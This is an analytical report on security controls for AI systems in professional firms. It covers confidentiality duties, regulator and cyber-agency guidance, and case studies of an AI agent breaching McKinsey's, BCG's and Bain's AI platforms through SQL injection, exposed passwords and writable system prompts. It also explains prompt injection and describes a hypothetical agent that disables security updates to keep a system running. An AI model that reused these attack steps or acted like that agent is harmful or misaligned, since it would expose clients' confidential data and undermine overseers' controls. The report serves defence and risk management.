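# Layered security controls for AI systems in professional firms: technical, workforce and AI-specific measures

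## What professional firms must protect and what AI systems change

Law firms, accounting firms and management consultancies collect information that their clients keep from almost everyone else, and use it to give the advice they sell. Many of these firms now run artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read this information, and some of the systems also act on it, for instance by sending email or filing documents. The firms protect the information with controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm. A control can be a technical setting, a rule for people or a contract term.

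Security controls for AI fall into three layers. The technical layer is conventional information security, such as authentication, encryption and patching. The workforce layer consists of the policies, training, supervision and checking duties that govern what staff do with AI. The AI-specific layer limits the AI system's data access, actions and behaviour. Security engineers call the use of overlapping controls "defence in depth". If one fails, another should still prevent the harm.

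### What the firms hold

A law firm that advises on a takeover knows the target's name, the highest price its client would pay and the day the client plans to announce. In a lawsuit, it knows which witness the client would rather not call and how much the client would settle for. Auditors receive ledgers, contracts and draft results before investors see them, and their working papers record which of the company's figures they doubt. Consultants hold cost data, pricing studies and plans for closures, sometimes for several competitors in one industry. Much of this information is valuable only while particular people do not have it. For example, a buyer's price limit loses its value once the seller knows it, and nobody can reset it like a stolen password.

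Confidentiality is the duty to keep the affairs of current and former clients private unless the client consents to disclosure or the law requires or permits it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, lists confidentiality among the duties most relevant to AI in its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026).

Legal privilege is narrower than confidentiality but stronger. It lets a client refuse to hand over certain communications with a lawyer, chiefly requests for legal advice and the advice itself, even when a court or an opponent demands them. Privilege depends on secrecy, so a breach of confidentiality can end it, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority warns that a lawyer who puts client information into a public AI tool may lose privilege for good. Its notice relies on a 2026 decision of the Upper Tribunal, an appeal body that hears immigration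 cases. The tribunal said that putting client letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain. That description is imprecise, because ChatGPT is not open source and a letter pasted into it does not appear on a web page. The case was also mainly about false legal authorities, and a court might well take a different view of text sent to a supplier under a strict business contract. Accountants and consultants owe confidentiality too, but most of their advice is not privileged.

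Law firms organise this information, and decide who may open it, by matter. A matter is one piece of work for one client, such as an acquisition or a lawsuit. Large firms also act for clients whose interests compete. An ethical wall keeps people working for one such client away from another's confidential files, usually through access restrictions in the document system, separate teams and an instruction not to discuss the work. Suppose one team advises a company on its bid for a rival, while another advises a bank that lends to that rival. If the conduct rules let the firm keep both clients, they do so partly because of the wall. A search tool that returned one team's notes to the other would breach the wall, even if nobody meant harm.

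Clients rarely choose the software their advisers use. The firm picks an AI supplier, which may build on another company's model and connect to further services. The Oregon State Bar's formal ethics opinion *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) warns that client information can in this way reach companies that the supplier's own policies do not mention. A leak damages the firm's reputation, and the firm may lose the client. The client may lose the deal or face an opponent who knows its settlement figure. Some of the people at risk, such as employees on a redundancy list or patients in a negligence file, did not choose the firm at all. Many companies also cannot decline an audit, because the law requires one.

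Professional bodies have started to ask whether clients should have a say in how firms use AI. Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reported in October that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, thinks firms may need client consent to use AI in some situations. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer must consider telling the client about planned AI use and must follow any client instructions that restrict it.

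### Three forms of AI use and the access each needs

The risk to a client depends heavily on how the firm connects the AI system to its other systems. The State Bar of California distinguishes among isolated tools that answer prompts, systems linked to other applications and data, and autonomous agents.

A chat tool is the simplest type of AI system. An associate might paste a clause from a share purchase agreement into it and ask for a plainer version. The tool needs no access to the firm's systems, but the supplier's computers receive whatever the associate pastes or uploads, from one clause to a whole file. The exposure therefore depends on the associate's judgement and on what the supplier may do with the text.

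An assistant that retrieves firm documents searches a document store and places the passages it finds in the model's input before the model answers. If a tax adviser asks what the firm has told clients about a certain relief, for example, the assistant might answer from three old memoranda. To do this, it needs standing permission to read the store, and often a searchable copy of the text. If that permission ignores the boundaries between matters, an answer for one client can draw on another client's file. This breaches the ethical wall even if the adviser never opens the file or knows that it exists.

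An AI agent plans steps and acts through tools, for example by opening files or sending email. A partner could ask one to collect signed confidentiality agreements from four bidders. The agent would read the mailbox, match attachments to the matter, save them in the right folder and send reminders to bidders who had not replied. To do this, it needs login credentials and permission to change records and email people outside the firm. This access may remain after the task ends. The State Bar of California lists email, messaging, document management, client files and calendars among the systems an agent may access, and warns of disclosure across matters.

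AI agents can do harm even when they leak no information. The Oregon State Bar describes a hypothetical website chatbot designed to turn visitors into clients. The system creates one agent to gather a visitor's details, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to update the firm's records. If an agent sends the letter without notifying a lawyer, the visitor may reasonably believe that the firm now represents them. In Oregon, the client's reasonable belief determines whether a lawyer-client relationship exists, so the firm could owe duties to someone none of its lawyers has met.

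Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider puts instructions into a model's input, often inside a document or an email, so that the model follows them. The user may never see these instructions.

Professional firms are exposed to prompt injection because much of their work involves reading other people's documents, many of which come from opponents and counterparties. With a chat tool, the damage may be limited to a misleading summary. A retrieval assistant can also access other clients' documents, and an agent may be able to send them.

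### The three layers in a firm

The table lists typical controls for each layer and the people who usually manage them. In a small practice, one partner may be responsible for all three layers.

| Layer | Typical controls | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Multi-factor login, encryption, network separation, secure code, patching | Head of information security, IT department |
| Workforce | List of approved tools, training, supervision, duty to check AI output | Firm management, risk and compliance staff, supervising professionals |
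| AI-specific | Limits on retrieval by matter, limits on an agent's actions, human approval, monitoring, a way to stop an agent | AI team and information security together, with the partner in charge of the matter |

Each layer of security protects a takeover file against a different risk. Multi-factor login keeps out a stranger who has stolen a password, but it doesn't stop an associate from pasting the file into a personal chatbot account. Rules and training address this use of unapproved AI tools for work, known as shadow AI. The firm must also limit what its own approved assistant can retrieve for each user, because neither login checks nor training will stop the assistant from showing the file to a colleague whom an ethical wall bars from seeing it.

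The boundaries between the layers are partly a convention. Least privilege, which means giving a person or system only the access its current task needs, was part of conventional security long before anyone applied it to AI agents. An AI system also runs on ordinary software, and a flaw there can expose everything behind it, so the cases at the consulting firms McKinsey, BCG and Bain belong to the technical layer. Contract terms with suppliers can support any of the three layers. Responsibility for the AI-specific layer tends to be the least settled, because technical staff can configure an assistant but only the people working on a matter know who should have access to that matter.

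### The professional duties behind the controls

Lawyers have a professional duty to take these precautions. Each American state writes its own conduct rules, and most follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 1.6(c) requires "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access to client information and its inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure. The ABA's commentary lists factors for judging whether efforts are reasonable: the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of a leak without further safeguards, the cost and difficulty of those safeguards, and how much they would interfere with the lawyer's work. A leak does not by itself prove a breach of the rule. Precautions that were adequate when a firm bought the software may not remain adequate, because the likelihood of a leak changes with what the system can access.

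Two further rules cover supervision. Model Rule 5.1 requires managing and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers follow the rules, and Model Rule 5.3 sets the same duty for their supervision of nonlawyers, including outside suppliers. In July 2024 the ABA applied all of these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which remains the usual starting point. Under the opinion, a lawyer must get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a self-learning tool, meaning one that may reuse its inputs in later answers. Standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. The ABA also expects managers to set clear AI policies and train their staff. It wrote the opinion mainly with tools that answer prompts in mind.

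California has since gone further with its 2026 guidance, which replaces a 2023 version. The state bar's committee wrote the new version after the California Supreme Court asked it to address agents. Its central principle is that diligence and supervision "must correspond to the level of system access and autonomy", so a lawyer who uses an isolated chat tool has less to supervise than one who gives an agent continuing access to a mailbox. Lawyers must evaluate and restrict an agent's access to firm systems. They must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review, and they must not let it file documents or communicate with a court on its own. They must also reassess the system periodically, because suppliers update their models and a tool's behaviour may change.

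Oregon's narrower opinion, which the bar's governors approved in February 2026, covers public-facing chatbots that law firms use on their websites for marketing and taking on new clients. The Oregon State Bar allows them if the lawyer understands the tool, keeps the information secure and monitors what the chatbot tells people. Lawyers owe some duties even to people who ask for help but never become clients, so the bar also advises lawyers to enter these people promptly in the firm's conflict-checking system.

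It is less clear whom, or what, an Oregon lawyer has to supervise. According to *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, the opinion applies rule 5.3 to the service provider and does not treat the AI agent itself as an "assistant". The opinion's main passage on the rule supports this reading, because the bar suggests checking a vendor's references and credentials, learning its security policies and hiring practices, and using confidentiality agreements. A later passage fits less well, because the bar cites the same rule when it advises lawyers to approve a chatbot's autonomous actions. The distinction would matter most to a firm that builds its own agent and so has no vendor to supervise. The bar would still hold that firm's lawyers responsible for the accuracy of all work product, including a chatbot's.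 A footnote to California's guidance instead places the supervision of "technological agents" under the duty of competence.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's warning notice of 17 August 2026 sets out the current position in England and Wales. The regulator sets outcomes and leaves firms to decide how to meet them. The notice states that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable for their work whatever tool helped to prepare it. Paragraph 2.1 of the code for firms requires effective governance, systems and controls. Paragraph 3.5 of the code for solicitors makes supervisors accountable for the work of the people they supervise, and paragraph 6.3 of both codes requires confidentiality.

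The regulator is more specific about client data. Solicitors should enter it into an AI system only where contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect it. They should satisfy themselves that the data stays in a secure environment that unauthorised third parties cannot access, that nobody trains a model on it without explicit authority, and that nobody keeps it longer than necessary. Paid products may lack these safeguards too. The notice concentrates on false citations and on client data in public tools, and has no separate rules for AI agents.

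According to the New Law Journal, the regulator received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. This figure is a poor guide to how often client data leaks through AI, because the regulator's open investigations cover inaccurate citations and supervision as well as confidentiality, and because many leaks would go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority also revised its general guidance, *Effective supervision*, in June 2026 and extended it to AI, though most of it concerns people. A supervisor may need some awareness of every file when work is high risk, but a small sample may be enough for standardised, low-risk work if it includes work that the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes an arrangement that the regulator would not regard as effective,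 in which a solicitor with their own caseload supervised ten paralegals and reviewed their work only every few months. An AI system can produce more drafts in a day than ten paralegals, so a firm that relies on supervision as its main control over AI needs to work out how much of the output one person can read.

Legal Cheek (2026) reported that the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, places agentic AI at the high-risk end of its scale, alongside drafting and court submissions. The board reportedly tells barristers to approach agentic AI with "absolute caution", but does not ask them to give up AI.

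The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* in March 2026. The guidance groups the ways to reduce the risk of a deficient output under four headings: system design and development; certification, which means evaluating and testing a tool for a particular use; staff education and governance; and review and oversight by a human in the loop, a person who directs, authorises or reviews what the system does as it runs. Design measures include rules that fix which tools a system may use and when it needs human authorisation. The council treats the four types of measure as partly interchangeable, so auditors may review a tool's output less extensively if the tool has performed consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it.

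That trade-off makes sense for audit quality, where a reviewer can still correct a wrong figure before the auditor signs. It works less well for confidentiality, because reviewing the output comes too late if the client's data has already left the firm. In its guidance, the Financial Reporting Council mentions the cyber security risk of putting a company's data into cloud-based AI applications, but then addresses only audit quality. An audit firm could follow this guidance and still have no plan for protecting client data from its AI tools. Accountants' duty of confidentiality comes instead from their ethics codes, which list it as a fundamental principle. Management consultants have no comparable regulator, and their obligations come mostly from client contracts and general law, such as the rules on personal data and inside information.

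### The advice of six cyber agencies

Conduct rules tell a firm that it must take care, and leave open most of what care means for an agent with a login. National cyber agencies have written about that in more detail. On 1 May 2026 six of them issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The other authors are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency of the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry in general, and their advice does not bind a law firm. They divide the risks of agents into five categories:

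- **Privilege risks** come from access beyond what the task needs. (Privilege here means access rights and has nothing to do with legal privilege.) In the agencies' example, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent, and the logs look normal. The agent has become a confused deputy, a trusted system with wide access that someone without that access induces to use it for them.
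- **Design and configuration risks** arise from how people set the system up. A system may check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and go on relying on the answer after it has stopped being right.
- **Behaviour risks** concern what the agent does. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might disable security updates, because updates require restarts. Attackers can also produce harmful behaviour through prompt injection.
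- **Structural risks** lie in the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one error or one compromised part can spread.
- **Accountability risks** appear afterwards, when a long chain of automated steps and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an action and who is responsible for it.

Much of the general advice is conventional. The agencies want organisations to have strong authentication, least privilege and tested incident plans in place before they introduce agents. They add measures for the agent itself, such as human approval of high-impact actions. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They also recommend handling AI security within established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, which is the main objection to treating the AI-specific layer as separate.

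Professional firms will find it hardest to follow the advice in the introduction to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Very little of a law firm's work fits that description, because even the fact that a company has hired takeover lawyers can be secret. Taken literally, the advice limits agents to booking rooms, preparing marketing material and searching published law, provided the search terms reveal nothing about a client.

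Practice has already moved beyond this restriction to low-risk work. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reported that big accounting firms such as PwC and Deloitte are adopting agentic AI for tasks including analysing financial statements. California's bar restricts agents that can reach client files but does not forbid them. The agencies also advise requiring human approval, in addition to agreement among several agents, for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk work. They recommend that organisations begin with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access and autonomy in stages. The restriction is therefore probably a starting point while standards and tests remain immature, although it is worded without that qualification.

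Even on that reading, firms have limited room to use agents. Access to sensitive data and the ability to take risky actions are separate problems. An agent that can read the files of one matter and prepare a draft for a lawyer handles very sensitive material but can do little with it. An agent that can search every mailbox and write to outsiders is dangerous because of both the data it can reach and the actions it can take. The agencies' sentence also excludes the drafting agent, since its task is sensitive, but I suspect many firms will use such agents anyway.

 

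A firm that does so departs from the published advice of six national agencies. If client data then leaks, a court or disciplinary body could well ask about that advice when judging whether the firm's efforts were reasonable. English solicitors must in any case be able to justify their decisions to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which expects them to record their reasons when they design controls and delegate work. For an agent on a client matter, they would need to record why the task requires the client's data, what the agent can do with that data, and who can stop the agent.

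## Conventional security for the systems that AI runs on

A firm can restrict what an AI agent reads and does, but those restrictions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. Most of that software is conventional. An AI assistant inside a firm is a web application with a database, and the language model is one component that the application calls.

When a consultant types a question, the browser sends it to an endpoint, an address on the firm's server that accepts one kind of request, such as saving a search or listing old chats. The server identifies the user, stores the question in a database and fetches relevant passages from the firm's documents. It joins them to the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, and only then calls the model, which often runs on a supplier's machines. The server also saves a copy of the answer in the database.

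McKinsey's assistant, Lilli, works roughly like this. Jacky Wright, then the consultancy's chief technology and platform officer, told The Stack in early 2025 that McKinsey had processed all its knowledge into vector stores, which are databases that find passages by similarity of meaning. Other software re-ranks and filters the results before the model writes an answer with citations. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 more than three quarters of McKinsey's staff used the tool every month. Anyone who breaks into the database behind such a tool can read the staff's questions without querying the model.

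### Controls along the path of a question

Authentication establishes who is sending a request. The server has to check the sender at every endpoint, because a program can skip the login page and send requests straight to an endpoint. It must also check that the sender is allowed to see the requested record. If the address of each saved chat ends in a number, and the server returns any chat requested without this check, users can read colleagues' chats by changing the number. Testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference.

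The next risk is SQL injection. Applications usually send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever the user typed, the user can type SQL and the database will run it. The defence, known for decades, is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with placeholders and sends the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Placeholders can stand only for values, so a programmer who lets a request choose the names of database columns has to check each name against a fixed list of permitted ones.

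Programs also need passwords and keys to log in to other programs. These must stay on the server, because anyone can read the code that a browser downloads. Encryption protects data in transit and on stolen disks, but it does little against SQL injection, because the database decrypts its rows for whoever controls the application's queries. To protect against that too, a firm must encrypt messages before they reach the database and hold the keys elsewhere, which makes old chats harder to search. Network separation limits who can reach a system and where an intruder can go next.

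Patching closes known flaws in software that the firm has bought. In a monthly threat report in 2026, the law firm Mishcon de Reya warned that about 30,000 systems remained exposed to a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use to manage remote access. The report also described a criminal group that enters through unpatched systems at the edge of a network and often deploys ransomware within 24 hours. Attackers also exploit old flaws. Lake (2026), in *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane*, reported that a decade-old flaw in the web language PHP was among the causes of a wave of AI-aided incidents in October.

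Consultancies and large law firms now write a good deal of their own code, and no supplier issues patches for it. To find flaws in this code, firms rely on code review and on penetration testing, in which they pay specialists to try to break in. Both take time, and Purna Doddapaneni, a partner at the consultancy Bain, said in *Devs are coding faster. Coding reviews are eating the gains* (Evans, 2026) that "the bottleneck has moved from writing code to trusting it." Six months earlier, news outlets had reported a password in Bain's web code.

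### McKinsey's Lilli, February to March 2026

On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a London start-up that sells automated attack testing, used an AI agent to attack McKinsey. The agent had no password or inside knowledge. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent first found public technical documentation for Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform, which described more than 200 endpoints. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those 22 recorded users' searches in the database.

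McKinsey's programmers had only partly protected that endpoint. A request to save a search contained a field name, such as "query", and a value, such as "airline pricing". The application handled the value safely, as a parameter, but inserted the field name directly into the SQL command, so anyone who wrote SQL in place of the field name could change the command. The agent detected that the database's error messages repeated the field names it sent word for word, which meant that the names were reaching the database unfiltered. It made fifteen attempts, using each error to work out more of the query's structure, until the database returned live data. It then used an insecure direct object reference to read individual employees' search histories.

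CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage. CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and removed the documentation from public view. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

By CodeWall's count, the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages that Lilli used for retrieval. It also found 95 model configurations, including system prompts. McKinsey (2026) replied on 11 March that it had fixed the flaw within hours. It said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any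 other unauthorised party.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, the security commentator Kiledjian separates what an attacker could have reached from what the agent opened and what it copied. CodeWall mostly describes what could have been reached, while McKinsey's statement concerns what was opened. CodeWall published no screenshots or attack code, so its totals might be row counts rather than counts of records that the agent read. Its figure for files has the weakest support. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall claims to have found the files' names and a direct download address for them, but NHI Mgmt Group points out that this is evidence about the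 files' metadata and does not show that the agent opened one.

McKinsey's investigation could find only what its logs recorded, and McKinsey did not say how far back they went, although Lilli had been running for more than two years. Its statement also does not mention the chat messages, although consultants who use such a tool for client work will inevitably type client information into it. CodeWall profits from alarming numbers. It ended its post with an invitation to prospective customers, and Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. By October it had raised $4 million, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the attacks on the three consultancies as demonstrations of the product. McKinsey confirmed that the flaw existed, so the attack is well established, but how much data the agent read remains uncertain.

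Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed this flaw for more than two years, and that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, also missed it when CodeWall ran a test. Kiledjian finds this plausible because most testing tools attack the values in a request and ignore the field names. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is safe.

Kiledjian also doubts whether CodeWall had permission. Price regards McKinsey's published policy for researchers who find flaws as explicit authorisation to test, but it is unclear whether the policy covered Lilli's live database. A law firm that publishes such a policy should state which systems it covers, because privileged files are still exposed when a tester reads them only to demonstrate a flaw.

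### Why writable system prompts matter

The 95 configurations raise a less familiar problem than stolen messages, because Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats and the flaw allowed writing as well as reading. CodeWall argues that one SQL command could have changed how Lilli answered every consultant who used it. An attacker might have skewed financial models, or made Lilli put confidential details into answers that consultants would then paste into client documents. The attacker might also have removed the instructions to refuse certain requests. CodeWall does not claim to have altered any prompt.

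A conventional flaw could thus have let an attacker rewrite the AI system's own safeguards. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that the causes were "classic AppSec failures", meaning ordinary failures of application security, but that the writable prompts created a risk for which traditional frameworks have no category. That second claim is too strong, because security teams have long protected configuration files against tampering, and a system prompt is a configuration file written in English. Tampering with a prompt is harder to notice, however, because the model goes on producing fluent answers, whereas a corrupted configuration file usually makes a program fail.

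The more a firm relies on prompts to enforce its security rules, the more damage a rewritten prompt can do. If a law firm's assistant keeps two competing clients' information separate only because its prompt tells it to, an attacker who deletes that instruction removes the ethical wall. If the document system blocks access to the files, as a later section describes, the model never receives them and no prompt can make it reveal them. Either way, a firm that stores its prompts beside its chats has created a common-cause failure, a single weakness that disables several controls at once.

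The first step is to store prompts outside the database that holds users' messages, so that a flaw in a search function does not give access to them. The application only needs to read its prompts, so its database account should not have permission to change them. That restriction alone would have blocked the single command that CodeWall describes. Changes to prompts should go through the firm's release process, with approval from a second person.

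Version history lets staff see who changed a prompt and when, and restore the earlier text. Kiledjian calls CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" too absolute, since some firms log database changes and would detect the modification. An integrity check can catch tampering sooner. Each time the application loads the prompt, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the text, compares this with the fingerprint of the approved version, and does not start if the two differ. An attacker who can also replace the approved fingerprint defeats the check, so the firm must keep that fingerprint elsewhere or sign it with a key that the application does not hold. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend cryptographic integrity checks for an agent's task definitions and constraints, and a way to roll back to a version known to work.

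All this slows down editing, and firms keep prompts in a database partly because they are easy to edit there. A firm might reasonably let staff change an assistant's tone quickly and reserve the full procedure for instructions that protect client information. McKinsey did not mention the prompts in its public statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has moved them.

### BCG and Bain, March to April 2026

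CodeWall next used its agent to target McKinsey's two closest rivals, reasoning that firms building similar products at a similar pace would make similar mistakes.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) portal for data and AI tools, with public documentation of 372 endpoints. One endpoint let anyone, including CodeWall's agent, run any SQL query and see the results without logging in. BCG seems to have built it for its own analysts, and the database account behind it could also change the data. CodeWall counted 3.17 trillion rows, mostly from datasets on employment, pay and consumer purchases that BCG had licensed from other companies. It also reports finding the names of 399 BCG staff matched to the consulting cases they worked on. CodeWall notified BCG on 12 March, and BCG closed the endpoint on 14 March, the day it received the full evidence.

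BCG declined to comment for CodeWall's post. It later described the system as an isolated data warehouse with anonymised, public data, according to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. This description may partly overlap with CodeWall's, because data vendors compile many such datasets from public profiles. However, a list that matches named staff to client cases would be neither anonymised nor public, and BCG's reported reply does not address it.

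Bain's Pyxis platform helps part of its private equity practice assess companies, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*. Users analyse consumer transactions from an outside supplier and can ask a chatbot questions. *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that CodeWall's agent took 18 minutes to find a username and password in JavaScript that the Pyxis website sent to every visitor. The agent logged in and found an endpoint that passed raw SQL to the database and leaked the results through error messages. The endpoint's account could read and write across 11 databases.

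There the agent found 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, including some in which employees of Bain's clients asked about competitors. The activity log held 36,869 login tokens, which work in place of a password and were each valid for 365 days. Another endpoint let the agent's account create new users in Bain's login directory, so an intruder could have kept access after Bain changed the password. Anyone who had logged in could read the chatbot's system prompt, which was more than 18,000 characters long. Bain replaced the password on 18 March, a day after CodeWall's first email, and fixed the remaining flaws on 19 March. According to CodeWall's timeline, the agent began finding critical flaws on 12 March, and CodeWall does not explain why it waited five days to tell Bain.

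Bain disputed CodeWall's account of the scale. According to Rankiteo's summary, Bain said that Pyxis runs separately from its core client systems and holds no proprietary data. AI Directory adds that Bain brought in outside specialists and installed further protections. Even if the purchase data came from a supplier, the questions did not, and they could reveal a company's concerns to its competitors. A food company, for example, might ask how many customers it lost to a particular rival. If the login directory CodeWall described also served other Bain systems, Pyxis was less separate than Bain suggests, but neither side has published enough to settle this.

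At all three firms, the agent got in through kinds of faults that security teams have known about for decades, without having to trick a model. The accounts it took over had far more access than their tasks needed. All three firms fixed the problems within days. Ordinary checks would have found some of the faults more easily than others. A scanner that searches web code for passwords would probably have caught Bain's, and a list of endpoints that work without a login would have exposed BCG's, but finding McKinsey's required a tester who thought to attack field names. The contents of the systems also differed. BCG's was mainly a data warehouse with an AI experiment attached, whereas McKinsey and Bain exposed what people had typed to an AI system.

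Three cases from one vendor cannot show how common such flaws are. CodeWall chose its targets for their prominence, and its posts give no count of the firms its agent failed to enter. But criminals have comparable tools. In June 2026, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an inexperienced attacker had breached 14 companies by having AI agents do the work. The contractor Booz Allen later tested whether 18 models could break into a live network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026), but other models matched it once they were given cheap supporting software. A firm can no longer rely on the
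 difficulty of finding an obscure flaw to keep it hidden.

### The prerequisites in Appendix A

Appendix A of the six cyber agencies' guidance lists the conventional measures that should be in place before any agent is deployed. The table applies the most relevant ones to the three cases. The verdicts are inferences from CodeWall's descriptions, on the assumption that each firm had applied the measure properly.

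| Prerequisite | McKinsey | BCG | Bain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication | Stops the attack at the 22 open endpoints | Stops the attack | Stops the login, if a password alone is not enough |
| Sanitisation of input | Stops the SQL injection | No help, because the endpoint existed to run queries | Keeps the intruder to the dashboard |
| Least privilege | Limits the intruder to the search log | Prevents changes to data and narrows what is readable | Limits the intruder to a few tables |
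| Short-lived credentials | No help, because the agent used no credentials | No help, for the same reason | Stops the login if the password has expired |
| Sandboxing | Protects the prompts if they are in another environment | Contains the damage to the warehouse | Contains the damage to Pyxis |
| Rate limiting | Little help against fifteen attempts | Slows bulk copying | Slows bulk copying |

Strong authentication has the best record in this exercise, but a firm must apply it to programs as well as people. The Bain password apparently belonged to a service account, which is used by software, so no person is there to confirm a login by phone. The firm can instead authenticate such an account with a certificate and refuse its logins from unfamiliar machines. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire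 when the job is complete. Under that rule, a password left in public code or a token in last month's log would have been useless to anyone who found it later.

Sandboxing means running a system in an isolated environment so that problems inside it cannot spread. BCG and Bain in effect argued that they had done this, which, if true, would explain why the damage stopped at one platform. Sandboxing does not protect whatever is inside the sandbox. A law firm's assistant is useful only if it can read client files, so the firm's most important data would be inside. Private networks would have helped more at McKinsey and BCG, whose tools served employees and had little need to be reachable from the public internet. Bain had less choice, since its clients also used Pyxis.

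Least privilege might have been the most valuable measure once the agent had gained access, although it does not prevent any of the attacks from getting in. An endpoint that records searches needs permission only to add rows to one table. If McKinsey's database had enforced that limit, the same injection would have exposed neither the chats nor the prompts. Under Appendix A, organisations should also withdraw extra rights as soon as a subtask ends.

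Several other measures on the list would have worked earlier, while the firms were still writing the code. The agencies recommend threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack the system, and they point to the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web application flaws that includes injection. They also tell organisations to use only components that the owner fully understands. At BCG, CodeWall found a data connection that still pointed to a deleted Amazon storage area. An outsider could have recreated that area under the same name and received whatever BCG exported to it.

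A few of the prerequisites would have made no difference. Checks that a message is intact and recent protect against someone who alters or replays traffic, which the agent did not need to do. Designing a system so that people can detect signs of deception addresses the AI model's behaviour, and no model deceived anyone here. Appendix A mixes technical and AI-specific controls, although its title describes them all as cyber security prerequisites. It omits penetration testing, but the agencies recommend regular tests in the body of the guidance, including tests aimed at what agents do.

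The last item in Appendix A is a tested incident plan. A criminal would not have emailed the three consultancies and waited, as the finder did. Outside help may also be scarce during an attack. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November 2026 taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found the incident response firms fully booked. A law firm would do better to sign a contract with responders before a breach than to try to hire them afterwards.

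The agencies also list supply chain risk management, which none of the three cases tested. Check Point Research (2026) reported in April that a tainted release of software from the password manager Bitwarden had reached 334 developers. The same bulletin described unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, through an outside vendor's systems. The intruders reportedly used shared contractor accounts, access keys and web addresses that they could guess. These are the same basic faults, but they are in a supplier's systems, where a firm's own security staff cannot find or fix them.

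## Contracts with AI suppliers and instructions from clients

A firm can patch its own servers but not its supplier's. Once a client's document leaves the firm, most of the firm's control over it comes from a contract. The contract sets out what the supplier may do with the document in normal operation, but it cannot physically prevent a breach, such as the supplier keeping a file it promised to delete.

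### The route of one document

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI drafting product to summarise a draft settlement agreement. The firm's document system sends the text to the company that runs the product. That company adds its own instructions and forwards everything to a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model and returns an answer. Copies may remain in the product's chat history, its search index, the provider's logs and both companies' backups. Either company may hire subcontractors for hosting or customer support, and a support engineer investigating an error may open the agreement.

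The firm first decides what to send, and no supplier term governs that decision. After that, how well the contract protects the material depends largely on how it defines client data. A definition limited to uploaded files leaves out prompts, where a lawyer may have typed the lowest figure the client would accept. The definition should include prompts, the system's answers and any index the supplier builds from the text.

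A product company's promise not to train on client text binds only that company, so the firm needs to see a matching promise from the model provider. Training is a risk because models can memorise their training data. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, cite experiments in which researchers extracted substantial parts of copyrighted books from commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The risk for a single document, such as a settlement agreement, is much lower because it would appear in the training data once, while well-known books probably appear many times. Langan and colleagues accept that this risk may be very small but doubt that it is zero.

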